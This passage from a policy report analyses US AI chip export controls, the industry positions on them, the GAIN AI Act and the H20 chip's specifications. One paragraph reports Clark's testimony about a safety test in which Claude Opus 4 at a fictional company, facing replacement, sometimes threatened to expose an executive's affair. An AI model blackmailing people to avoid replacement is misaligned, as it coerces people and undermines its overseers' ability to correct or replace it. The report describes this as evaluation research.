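Amodei added that $6 million was the cost of one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was between a third and a half of what a major American developer had. He therefore thought DeepSeek showed what talented engineers could do with many chips. The chips reportedly included H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal to sell there. He took this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since an unrestricted company would have bought only H100s.

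By the formula above, two to three times DeepSeek's computing power should have put American developers roughly three to five months ahead. Clark (2025), in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, reported that on some of Anthropic's national-security tests, both the original R1 and a May update were about six months behind when they were released. In one test, models had to speed up the training of another AI model. The updated R1 achieved a median gain of 8.5%, against 200% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. On tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, it scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. But Clark also reported that R1 beat the newest Claude models on a set of very hard questions about biological weapons. Anthropic keeps tests like these private so that developers cannot train for them, but this also prevents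 outsiders from repeating them.

Opponents of the Diffusion Rule drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. *America Last*, published by the cloud provider Oracle in February 2025, called DeepSeek a "vivid reminder" that the rule worked only if the American lead in chips and AI was large enough for supply limits to constrain China. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that the controls were hurting American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to Just Security. The lost sales looked like a high price if years of restrictions had produced only a six-month advantage.

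Part of Amodei's explanation supports this side. He wrote that R1 had been cheap to build because developers had only just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In this method, a model learns from rewards for correct answers. When a method is new, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings large gains, so several companies could produce good models at once. He expected this to end as budgets for the method grew to hundreds of millions of dollars. But if researchers keep finding new methods, developers with few chips will keep getting chances to catch up.

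Anthropic was also inconsistent about how far the controls had affected DeepSeek. In January, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than its American competitors. On 30 April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) used the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work" and cited DeepSeek's admission that chip restrictions were its main constraint. Both statements can be true if DeepSeek trained its models on chips it had obtained before the restrictions took full effect and then struggled to get more. In that case, R1 is evidence only that the controls had not yet had their full effect, not that they had worked. The April post also says the restrictions are why Chinese developers need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. But in the longer quotation in Anthropic's comment, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributes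 part of that difference to less efficient use of data, which chip controls do not cause.

### What the lead is for

Amodei described two possible worlds in 2026 or 2027. If China got millions of chips, it and the United States would both have AI capable of very rapid scientific and military progress. China could then devote more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its larger industrial base, might take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

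He was careful to call this a possibility. Anthropic was less careful in its comment three months later, writing that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". The difference matters because a costly policy to secure a lead of a year or so is much easier to justify if that lead can become permanent.

Amodei also wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian governments and that everyone, including people in China, should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The second point is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in September 2025, reported by Chhabra, to stop serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China or other restricted regions. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected to Amodei's vision itself, which it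 summarised as a choice between American and Chinese ownership of all-powerful AI.

Timing is another weak point. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arriving soon. If it is decades away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the United States will have given up a large market for a lead that ends before superintelligence arrives. The reasoning is sound, but the article's evidence was that AI progress had plateaued, which rapid advances during 2026 contradicted.

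Clark put more weight on safety. He told the committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because AI systems can help people do harm and act in ways their makers did not intend. To illustrate the second risk, he described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Clark said models from every major developer behaved similarly in such tests, and that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

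He offered some evidence for that contrast. DeepSeek had published no policy committing it to test for dangerous abilities, and its updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 of them. But this evidence concerns misuse and does not show that Chinese engineers would be worse at preventing a model from blackmailing someone, a problem American developers had not solved either.

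His testimony also suggests an argument he did not spell out, that a longer lead over China would give democracies time to be careful. A developer that is a year ahead can spend three months fixing a dangerous fault and still be first, but one that is only two weeks ahead cannot.

### What Anthropic asked for

In its March submission, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to ban the H20 and to tighten the Diffusion Rule, under which most countries belonged to a middle tier with a cap on chip purchases. It made three requests about the rule in April:

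- **Orders without a licence.** Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a government review, and these orders did not count towards their country's cap. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because a smuggler could place several orders just below it. Thirty such orders would bring in about 51,000 chips, more than the 50,000 or so that the cap allowed a whole country. Anthropic proposed no figure, leaving that to the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee.
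- **Tiers that reflect risk.** Middle-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to buy more chips if they signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling and align their export controls with American ones. Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies.
- **Enforcement.** The Bureau of Industry and Security should have more money and staff to detect violations.

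The company also opposed any pause while officials revised the rule, arguing that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips before it took effect.

Anthropic's requests were not all as strict as their reputation suggests. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reported that Anthropic wanted tighter limits on middle-tier countries. That was true of small orders, but a trusted country could have ended up with more chips than under the original rule.

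Anthropic also supported caps on friendly countries for a reason that had little to do with China's abilities. It warned in its comment that data centres might move abroad, as the manufacture of chips, solar panels and batteries had done, and said the caps would ensure that American firms built the new infrastructure in America. Since chips and electrical equipment were scarce, a data centre in the Gulf could mean one fewer in the United States. This is an argument for industrial policy, and it weakens the claim that the rule was purely about security. It also contradicts Huang's view that American chips should spread as widely as possible.

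The administration announced the end of the rule thirteen days after Anthropic's post. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that officials promised a replacement but gave no date. Anthropic did not change its position. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* and called strict export controls a crucial next step. In December Chhabra said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up, and urged the government not to approve the H200 for export to China.

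### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, agreed with it on restricting exports to China but wanted looser rules for most other countries. In OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but opening the top one to any country that committed to democratic principles for AI and posed little risk of diversion. The middle tier would contain only countries with a record of allowing controlled technology to be diverted. OpenAI would therefore have capped countries only after they lost Washington's trust, whereas the rule capped most countries until they earned it. OpenAI would have kept China in the bottom tier and wanted Washington to coordinate bans on Huawei's chips abroad. Like Huang, OpenAI wanted to spread American technology, but it did not share his wish to sell it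 to China.

By August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly doubting that the controls worked. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*), he said that China could probably build inference capacity faster than the United States. When the reporters asked whether fewer GPUs reaching China would be reassuring, he answered, "My instinct is that doesn't work" (Newsio, 2025, *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat*). His reasons were that "you can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing", and that China might build its own factories or find other ways round (The Standard, *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*).

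Altman called this an instinct and offered no data for it. His point about factories is also compatible with Anthropic's view that China would need longer to build them than the few years that mattered. He did not propose selling China more chips. The following February, he told CNBC that Chinese companies were making "remarkable" progress and were near the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026).

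Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, supported the Diffusion Rule's security goals but objected to "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which Google is one. It asked for "balanced" controls, simpler licensing and, like Anthropic, a better-funded Bureau of Industry and Security. It did not ask for looser limits on chips for China.

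Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models for others to download, was mainly worried about controls on models. In March it told the White House that export controls on such models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The article discloses that its author's partner works at Anthropic. Anthropic, unlike Meta, wanted export restrictions on some model weights as well as on chips. Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Like Huang, Meta expected foreign developers to build on Chinese technology if they could not get American technology.

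### Whether racing makes AI less safe

If the first country to build powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, each side has a reason to skip any safety test that would delay it by a few weeks. A company that tells governments they are in such a race may make the danger worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that there was still far too much obsession with beating China at the hearing where Clark testified.

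Anthropic's best answer is that export controls widen the American lead by slowing Chinese developers, whereas subsidies and lighter regulation do so by speeding up American ones. Controls don't require anyone in the United States to hurry, so someone who believes the race will happen anyway can support them as one of the less dangerous ways to compete.

An American developer's nearest competitor is usually another American developer, and Amodei expected several US companies to have the millions of chips they needed. A year's lead over China would give Anthropic no time to be careful if OpenAI were a month behind it. The companies could use the lead for safety only if a law or an agreement slowed all of them together. Anthropic's proposals went partway towards this. In its March submission, the company said that the government should require developers to test their systems if evidence showed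 critical risks to national security, and Clark asked Congress to pay for federal testing.

But the industry also used competition with China as one of its main arguments against regulation. In May 2025 Altman urged senators to avoid rules that could slow American companies in the race (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*). Anthropic adapted its language to the same political mood. Platformer found that the company's March submission used the word "safety" only when referring to the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and presented AI's risks as matters of national security.

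Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Fortune (2025) in January that the controls had put China on high alert about chips and encouraged companies around the world to avoid American components. She called it an "open question" whether the policy had been wise, but saw no sense in reversing it, because that harm had already been done and China's main chipmaker was still about two generations behind. Her reasoning supports enforcing the existing controls more than adding new ones, which could cause further harm of the same kind.

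Safety came up at Clark's hearing alongside talk of a race. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army", and the Republican Neal Dunn asked Clark about the blackmail experiment.

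## Microsoft, Amazon and the GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, addressed how chip sales to China affected American buyers, whereas Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed mainly about what the chips would do for China. Its main Senate sponsors, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, argued that American companies were waiting for chips while vendors sold them to Chinese competitors. Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment" on a podcast in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). A senator could support the act without accepting Amodei's forecasts about powerful AI, but had to believe that there was a shortage and that sales to China made it worse.

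### Three versions of the bill

On 9 October 2025, the Senate passed one version of the act as part of its annual defence bill. Banks and Warren had filed the text in early September, and it appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A law firm's summary of the passed section in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) closely matches the filed text.

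The amendment opened with a non-binding statement that the government should refuse licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Its binding part reached much slower chips. It covered a chip that met any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2;
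- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

The bandwidth tests mattered most for China, because they would have put the April restriction on the H20 into law.

The amendment would also have required a licence to export these chips to any country outside certain groups of partners. Vendors would have had to certify that Americans had come first, but only for sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo or to "countries of concern". It defined countries of concern as those that US intelligence assessed to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A legal summary published by Mondaq also lists a promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market, but neither the filed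 text nor Pagano and colleagues' summary contains it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the measure in a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September. Its president, Neuffer (2025), wrote that no company could make the required certification in practice. He complained that the measure covered chips for gaming consoles, extended controls to more than 140 new countries, and let any American halt a sale indefinitely by signalling an interest in buying. He warned that officials might treat the normal production time for made-to-order chips as a backlog, and that vendors would have to publish confidential prices and customer details.

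The stand-alone bills that followed met many of these complaints. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's China committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October. Banks, Warren and four other senators, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, introduced the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) six days later. Both bills left out chips that vendors neither designed nor marketed for data centres. They required licences only for buyers that were in listed countries, including China, Hong Kong and Macau, or were owned by companies based in those countries. They also added an exemption for "trusted" American companies.

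| | Senate amendment, October | House bill, 31 October | Senate bill, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where vendors need a licence | Most countries outside partner groups | Countries of concern and their companies | Countries of concern and their companies |
| Chips not meant for data centres | Covered if fast enough | Excluded | Excluded |
| Notice to American buyers | 15 business days, with price and quantity | 15 days, with contents left to BIS | 15 business days, with no duty to publish prices or customers |
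| Meaning of "backlog" | Undefined | Documented orders that miss normal delivery times | Documented orders that miss normal delivery times |
| Exemption for trusted companies | None | Yes | Yes, with a preference for American-made chips |

### One order under the Senate bill

Suppose the November Senate bill is law and an American vendor agrees to sell 20,000 data-centre chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. The chips calculate slowly by American standards, but their memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second. The limit is 1,400, so the vendor needs a licence.

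Before applying, the vendor has to give American buyers a right of first refusal, which is a chance to buy the chips before the intended customer does. It publishes a notice that the chips are available and waits at least 15 business days. A start-up in Ohio asks for 5,000 chips and a university for 1,000. Each then has another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards buying, perhaps by paying a deposit. Only the start-up pays, so the vendor sells 5,000 chips in Ohio and has 15,000 left for Shanghai. If the start-up asks on the last day of the notice period and pays on the last day of its own, the process takes six weeks. BIS would have had to write rules on when a vendor could disregard a request like the university's.

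The vendor must then check its other orders. A cloud provider in Virginia has ordered 30,000 of the vendor's newest chips, which use the same manufacturing process and kind of memory as the chips for Shanghai. Delivery normally takes six months, but the vendor expects it to take nine. Under the bill that is a backlog, so the vendor cannot honestly certify that it has none, and BIS must deny the licence without that certification. The Shanghai company therefore cannot buy the slower chips, even though the Virginia company has no use for them.

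If the Virginia order is on time, the vendor still has to certify that it cannot reasonably foresee a backlog in the 12 months after the export, or a cut in important production capacity for American customers. It must also certify that it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans get. These certifications would not entitle it to a licence, because BIS would still review the application under its usual policy, which for the fastest chips was a presumption of denial throughout 2025.

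The October amendment would have been harder on the vendor. The vendor would have had to state the price and quantity in its notice, and a government website would have let several small American buyers combine their requests to take the whole shipment. Because the amendment did not define a backlog, officials might have counted any unfilled American request as part of one, even if the request was not late.

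Warren said the measure would keep small businesses and start-ups from having to wait behind China's technology giants, but vendors could still serve large American companies first. Both stand-alone bills barred officials from choosing among American buyers. If a start-up and Amazon had each asked for all 20,000 chips, the vendor could have sold every one to Amazon.

### What Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain

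On 13 November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in supporting the act. Their support put both companies at odds with Nvidia, a supplier they could not easily replace. Microsoft had backed the act publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately expressed support in the Senate, according to Reuters' account in BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. Anthropic also supported it. Google, Meta and President Trump had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

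Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* reports that supporters argued the bill would protect American supply chains and give cloud providers first access to scarce chips. Many companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, so a provider could argue that its priority access would also benefit its customers. The bill would also have left fewer chips for Chinese cloud companies, which compete with Amazon and Microsoft in some foreign markets.

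The exemption offered the cloud providers a more definite benefit, because they needed export licences to install advanced chips in their own data centres in many countries outside the United States. Under the stand-alone bills, a "trusted United States person" could ship the chips without those licences to any country that was not a country of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of them once they were running. investingLive (2025) reported that the bill's corporate backers favoured this clause.

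To qualify, a company would have had to secure its data centres against theft and smuggling, submit to annual audits or attestations, and have no more than 10% of its ultimate ownership held by entities based in countries of concern. It would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power, measured by TPP, in the United States. A company with the equivalent of 600,000 H100s there could therefore have installed up to another 600,000 abroad. Neither bill limited how many of those could go to one country, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at about 50,000. BIS might have added limits in its regulations, but the bills did not require it to.

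Microsoft's plans in the United Arab Emirates show why this mattered to the company. In early November, Fortune (2025) reported an agreement for Microsoft to send advanced Nvidia chips there, days after Trump told CBS News that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced ones. The Emirates' access to chips was tied to its promise to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. A company planning data centres years ahead would have preferred a standing exemption to permission that depended on such a deal.

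Microsoft had wanted something similar for months. In July its president, Brad Smith, proposed the Emirates' agreement with Washington as a template for other countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He described "a trusted cloud, a trusted data center" with the same controls as in the United States, and wanted foreign partners such as G42, an AI company in the Emirates, to be able to qualify too. The bills were narrower, since only American companies could be trusted persons. Those with large American data centres would have gained most, because the more they had at home, the more they could install abroad.

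The exemption has a security justification, because a chip that Microsoft owns and guards in Abu Dhabi is harder to smuggle than one sold to a local company. But neither bill restricted who could rent computing power in an exempt data centre, and a Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips. BIS did not address remote access until November 2026, in a separate rule.

A company could also support the exemption without supporting priority for American buyers over China. The amendment that passed the Senate in October did not contain the exemption, according to the summary by Pagano and colleagues. The exemption was introduced in a House bill less than two weeks before the Journal's report. It gave Microsoft and Amazon a reason to support the bill whether or not they believed that China was taking chips from Americans.

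### The objections

Nvidia denied there was any problem to solve. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, a spokesperson said the company would "never deprive American customers" to serve other countries, and that the bill would restrict competition in every industry using mainstream computing chips. Nvidia also compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "doomer science fiction", and accused pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply.

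The comparison fits the October amendment, which would have required licences for exports to most of the world. It fits the stand-alone bills less well. They limited the new licence requirement to countries of concern and would have removed an existing requirement for many American data centres abroad, some of which Nvidia would have supplied.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, adopted Nvidia's argument and added that the bill was protectionist. Howell wrote that chip controls were originally meant to keep the most advanced technology from China, whereas this bill rationed older chips in favour of American customers. The criticism is largely fair, since the sponsors openly promoted the bill as a way to put American buyers first. But he described the older chips as "not otherwise restricted" for Chinese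 users, although the H20 had needed a licence since April. Howell also warned that the paperwork could slow deliveries to American as well as foreign customers, and that lower foreign revenue would leave vendors with less to spend on research.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (3 December 2025) gave a more detailed critique. It argued that a right of first refusal discourages the original buyer, who may spend months negotiating only to lose the goods to someone else. A Chinese customer would therefore offer less, or go to a supplier whose sales Americans could not interrupt. Foreign vendors could also use the public notices to undercut American vendors. This last objection applies more strongly to the October amendment, under which prices would be published, than to the Senate's November bill, which exempted vendors from disclosing prices, customers, contract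 terms or delivery schedules. The House bill let BIS decide what the notice would contain.

Brookings also thought that the bill's language invited arbitrary decisions. If a vendor honestly expected no delay but a factory in Taiwan then fell behind, officials could decide in hindsight that the vendor should have foreseen it. Brookings found the definition of a backlog just as uncertain, since it depended on "commercially standard" delivery times. If a vendor quoted cautious dates, officials could decide that a normal delivery should be faster.

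The definition could equally have made the law too weak. If strong demand makes every customer wait a year, a year may be the commercially standard time, and an order that takes a year is not late. The kind of general shortage the sponsors described might then not have counted as a backlog.

The article discloses that Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, which both companies supported, so their donations do not explain its position.

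The industry's two main objections are hard to reconcile. If no American was waiting for chips, Nvidia could have certified this, and the law would have delayed each sale to China by a few weeks. Nvidia would have been unable to certify it only if Americans were waiting, or if officials treated ordinary production times as a shortage. Neuffer feared that officials would do so, which was reasonable while "backlog" had no definition. After November, the dispute depended much more on whether the shortage was real.

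### Whether American buyers were waiting for chips

Supporters of the bill quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, who said of the company's chips on an August 2025 earnings call that "everything's sold out", according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. MacKenzie, who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, also wrote that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, about 12 months ahead. The group had used Huang's remark in its September letter to the Senate, which argued that production capacity was finite in the near term (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). The group's president, Brad Carson, concluded that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use".

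Others saw no shortage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years, according to CSIS. Brookings quoted two executives whose remarks weaken their own companies' case for the bill. On 29 October Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that for several years the company had not really lacked chips but had been "short the space or the power". The next day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", but that it might at some point become chips. Two weeks later the Journal reported that both companies wanted a law giving them priority for chips.

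These statements can all be true because buyers were in different positions. Microsoft is one of Nvidia's largest customers and can order far in advance, so it may have received its chips on time and then struggled to find electricity for them. A smaller buyer might have had power but no chips. A start-up renting from Microsoft would have had to wait whether Microsoft was short of chips or power, but more chips would have helped only if Microsoft had the power to run them. Huang's remark establishes that Nvidia had buyers for everything it was making, but not that Chinese demand left American buyers short.

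How Chinese orders affected American buyers' wait for chips depends on whether those buyers wanted the finished chips Nvidia made for China or the factory capacity and memory used to make them.

Few American companies wanted the finished chips. They could buy the H100, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, or something newer. Neuffer wrote that some of the chips covered by the amendment had limited demand in the United States. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 inventory and orders because it no longer expected enough demand for them. It could have avoided much of that loss if many American customers had wanted the chip.

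The argument about capacity is better. The amendment stated that making chips for China was "taking up production capacity" that could have served Americans, and the stand-alone Senate bill applied its backlog test to chips with a "substantially similar" production process, infrastructure or supply. Chips from different generations can compete for the same packaging lines and specialised memory even when customers would never treat them as substitutes. By reusing materials at short notice, Nvidia cut its expected loss on the H20 by about a fifth. A vendor that planned a year ahead could presumably have moved more capacity, since it would not yet have committed the memory or started the wafers.

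Nvidia's figures give a rough upper estimate of how much this would have helped. The company said that it lost about $8 billion of H20 orders in the quarter ending in July 2025, when its total revenue was about $47 billion. If it had turned all that capacity into chips for other customers, with the same value, supply to them would have risen by about 17%. Adding a fraction s to supply shortens a queue as follows:

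new wait = old wait ÷ (1 + s)

At 17%, a 12-month wait falls to a little over 10 months. The reduction would have been smaller if Nvidia could convert only part of the capacity, or if some of the chips had gone to buyers in Europe or the Gulf. It could have been larger if a wafer of H20s brought in less revenue than a wafer of Blackwell chips, because the capacity used for $8 billion of H20s could then have produced more than $8 billion of Blackwell chips. In either case, stopping sales to China would have shortened the wait for American buyers but not ended it.

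By the time Congress was debating the bill, there was less chip capacity to redirect from Chinese buyers to American ones. According to Huang, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero by October 2025. Beijing was also discouraging purchases of the H20. The amendment described Chinese buyers as currently taking chips from Americans, but few American chips were legally reaching them.

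The sponsors had a stronger case about future sales, because the more similar a chip for China is to the ones Americans buy, the more directly its sales compete with sales in the United States. MacKenzie reported that Nvidia was developing the B30A for China, a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H100. It would have used the same supplies as the chips that Americans had been booking a year ahead. The same applies to the H200, which Trump cleared for sale to China that December and which American companies can use unmodified.

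### How the bill fell out of the defence act

The GAIN AI Act got through the Senate more easily than its support there might suggest. Its backers placed it in a package of amendments that Washington Technology described as noncontroversial. According to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), the Senate adopted a substitute text for the whole defence bill on 9 October without a recorded vote, then passed the bill by 77 votes to 20. Because the bill set the year's military policy, some of the 77 senators who voted for it may have had no view on chip exports.

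Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed a similar amendment to the House defence bill, but Mondaq reports that it was blocked from reaching a floor vote. The act's survival therefore depended on negotiations between the two chambers over the final text.

The White House worked against the GAIN AI Act from the start. In September, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the measure would undermine its plan to spread American chips around the world and conflict with recent agreements on sales to China. Some officials also considered a new law unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already control exports, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*.

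*White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that by 20 November White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the act. Huang met lawmakers in Washington in early December. Congress then left the act out of the final NDAA. The law, which Trump signed that month, still has a whole section on AI and other emerging technologies, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

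Nvidia had won, but 3DTested, a hardware news site, pointed out that China's own restrictions on importing Nvidia's products had greatly reduced the value of the victory. The administration also adopted part of the idea it had opposed when BIS began requiring a certificate about American orders for H200 sales in January 2026. But BIS could remove that requirement by changing a regulation, whereas repealing the GAIN AI Act would have taken another act of Congress.

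### The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Supporters of controls concluded that they had to limit the administration's discretion. In December 2025 they proposed the Secure and Feasible Exports Chips Act (SAFE Chips Act), which would have written the existing limits on chip exports to China into law, according to 3DTested. They dropped the argument about priority for American buyers and went back to restricting what China could have. The bill would have prevented changes like the one Trump announced for the H200 that same month. Congress had not enacted it by January, when BIS began to consider H200 sales case by case.

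The AI OVERWATCH Act (Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology to Covered High-Risk Actors Act) got further. After the H200 decision, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a version that would have let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it can with large arms sales. The Senate version, led by Banks and Warren with two more senators from each party, would require BIS to demand a licence for exports of certain chips to countries of concern.

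Officials can weaken such a law by redefining the chips it covers. Mast addressed this in an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June 2026. It would let BIS change the technical definition of a covered chip only if the change did not harm national security and BIS consulted congressional committees and other agencies at least 30 days beforehand. The GAIN AI Act was looser, allowing BIS to add new technical tests after two or three years, depending on the version, if it first asked for public comment.

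In July 2026 Banks secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia and AMD reportedly lobbied against the act. It offered cloud providers less than the GAIN AI Act had, because requiring a licence for exports to China does not speed up American orders. A related proposal, the Chip Security Act, dealt with tracking chips after export.

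*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its defence bill, while only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. The AI OVERWATCH Act was therefore at an earlier stage than the GAIN AI Act had been at the same point in 2025, when the full Senate had already voted. It was still a proposal in early December, and its sponsors had to keep it in the final text during negotiations like those that had removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

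## The H20 dispute and the value of a weaker chip

The bandwidth tests in the GAIN AI Act would have covered Nvidia's H20. The H20 computes slowly enough to stay under the 2023 limits but reads its memory faster than the H100, which those limits keep out of China. Between April and August 2025, the US government blocked the H20, promised to license it, and then asked for a share of the revenue. Throughout, the two sides disagreed about how much a Chinese developer gains from a chip with slow computation but fast memory.

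### The H20 beside the H100

The table's datasheet figures come from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and Nvidia's H100 page. Nvidia's page lists speeds with sparsity, so the table shows half those values.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 990 | 15% |
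| Processing speed, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,840 | 15% |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 119% |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia kept it that low because the 2023 rule's lower band starts at 2,400 for a chip of this size. The processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would also have put it in the lower band. When the specifications became known in November 2023, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

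Training speed depends mostly on processing speed, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on that measure. A training job that takes 1,000 H100s a month would need about 6,700 H20s to finish in the same time, and more in practice, because linking extra chips wastes some of their capacity.

Text generation depends on how many people share the chip. With n users, a model stored in 16-bit numbers performs roughly n operations for each byte of weights that the chip fetches. The roofline formula then gives, in trillions of operations per second,

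H20 = the smaller of 148 and 4.0 × n

H100 = the smaller of 990 and 3.35 × n

With one user, the H20 is 19% faster than the H100. It reaches its limit at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. By 295 users, the H100 has reached its full advantage and is 6.7 times as fast. This simple calculation leaves out the stored context of each conversation, which the chip must also read from memory. When conversations are long, this extra reading means the H20 stays faster up to a larger number of users.

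The length of the prompt also matters, because a chip's arithmetic speed determines how fast it processes the prompt. Suppose one person uses a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. Each token of the prompt takes about 140 billion operations, and each token of the answer requires the chip to read all 70 gigabytes of weights.

| Request | Time on an H20 | Time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
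| 10,000-token prompt, 500-token answer | 13.5 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| 1,000-token prompt, 5,000-token answer | 88 seconds | 105 seconds |

On these figures the H20 finishes first whenever the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer.

### Why inference came to matter more

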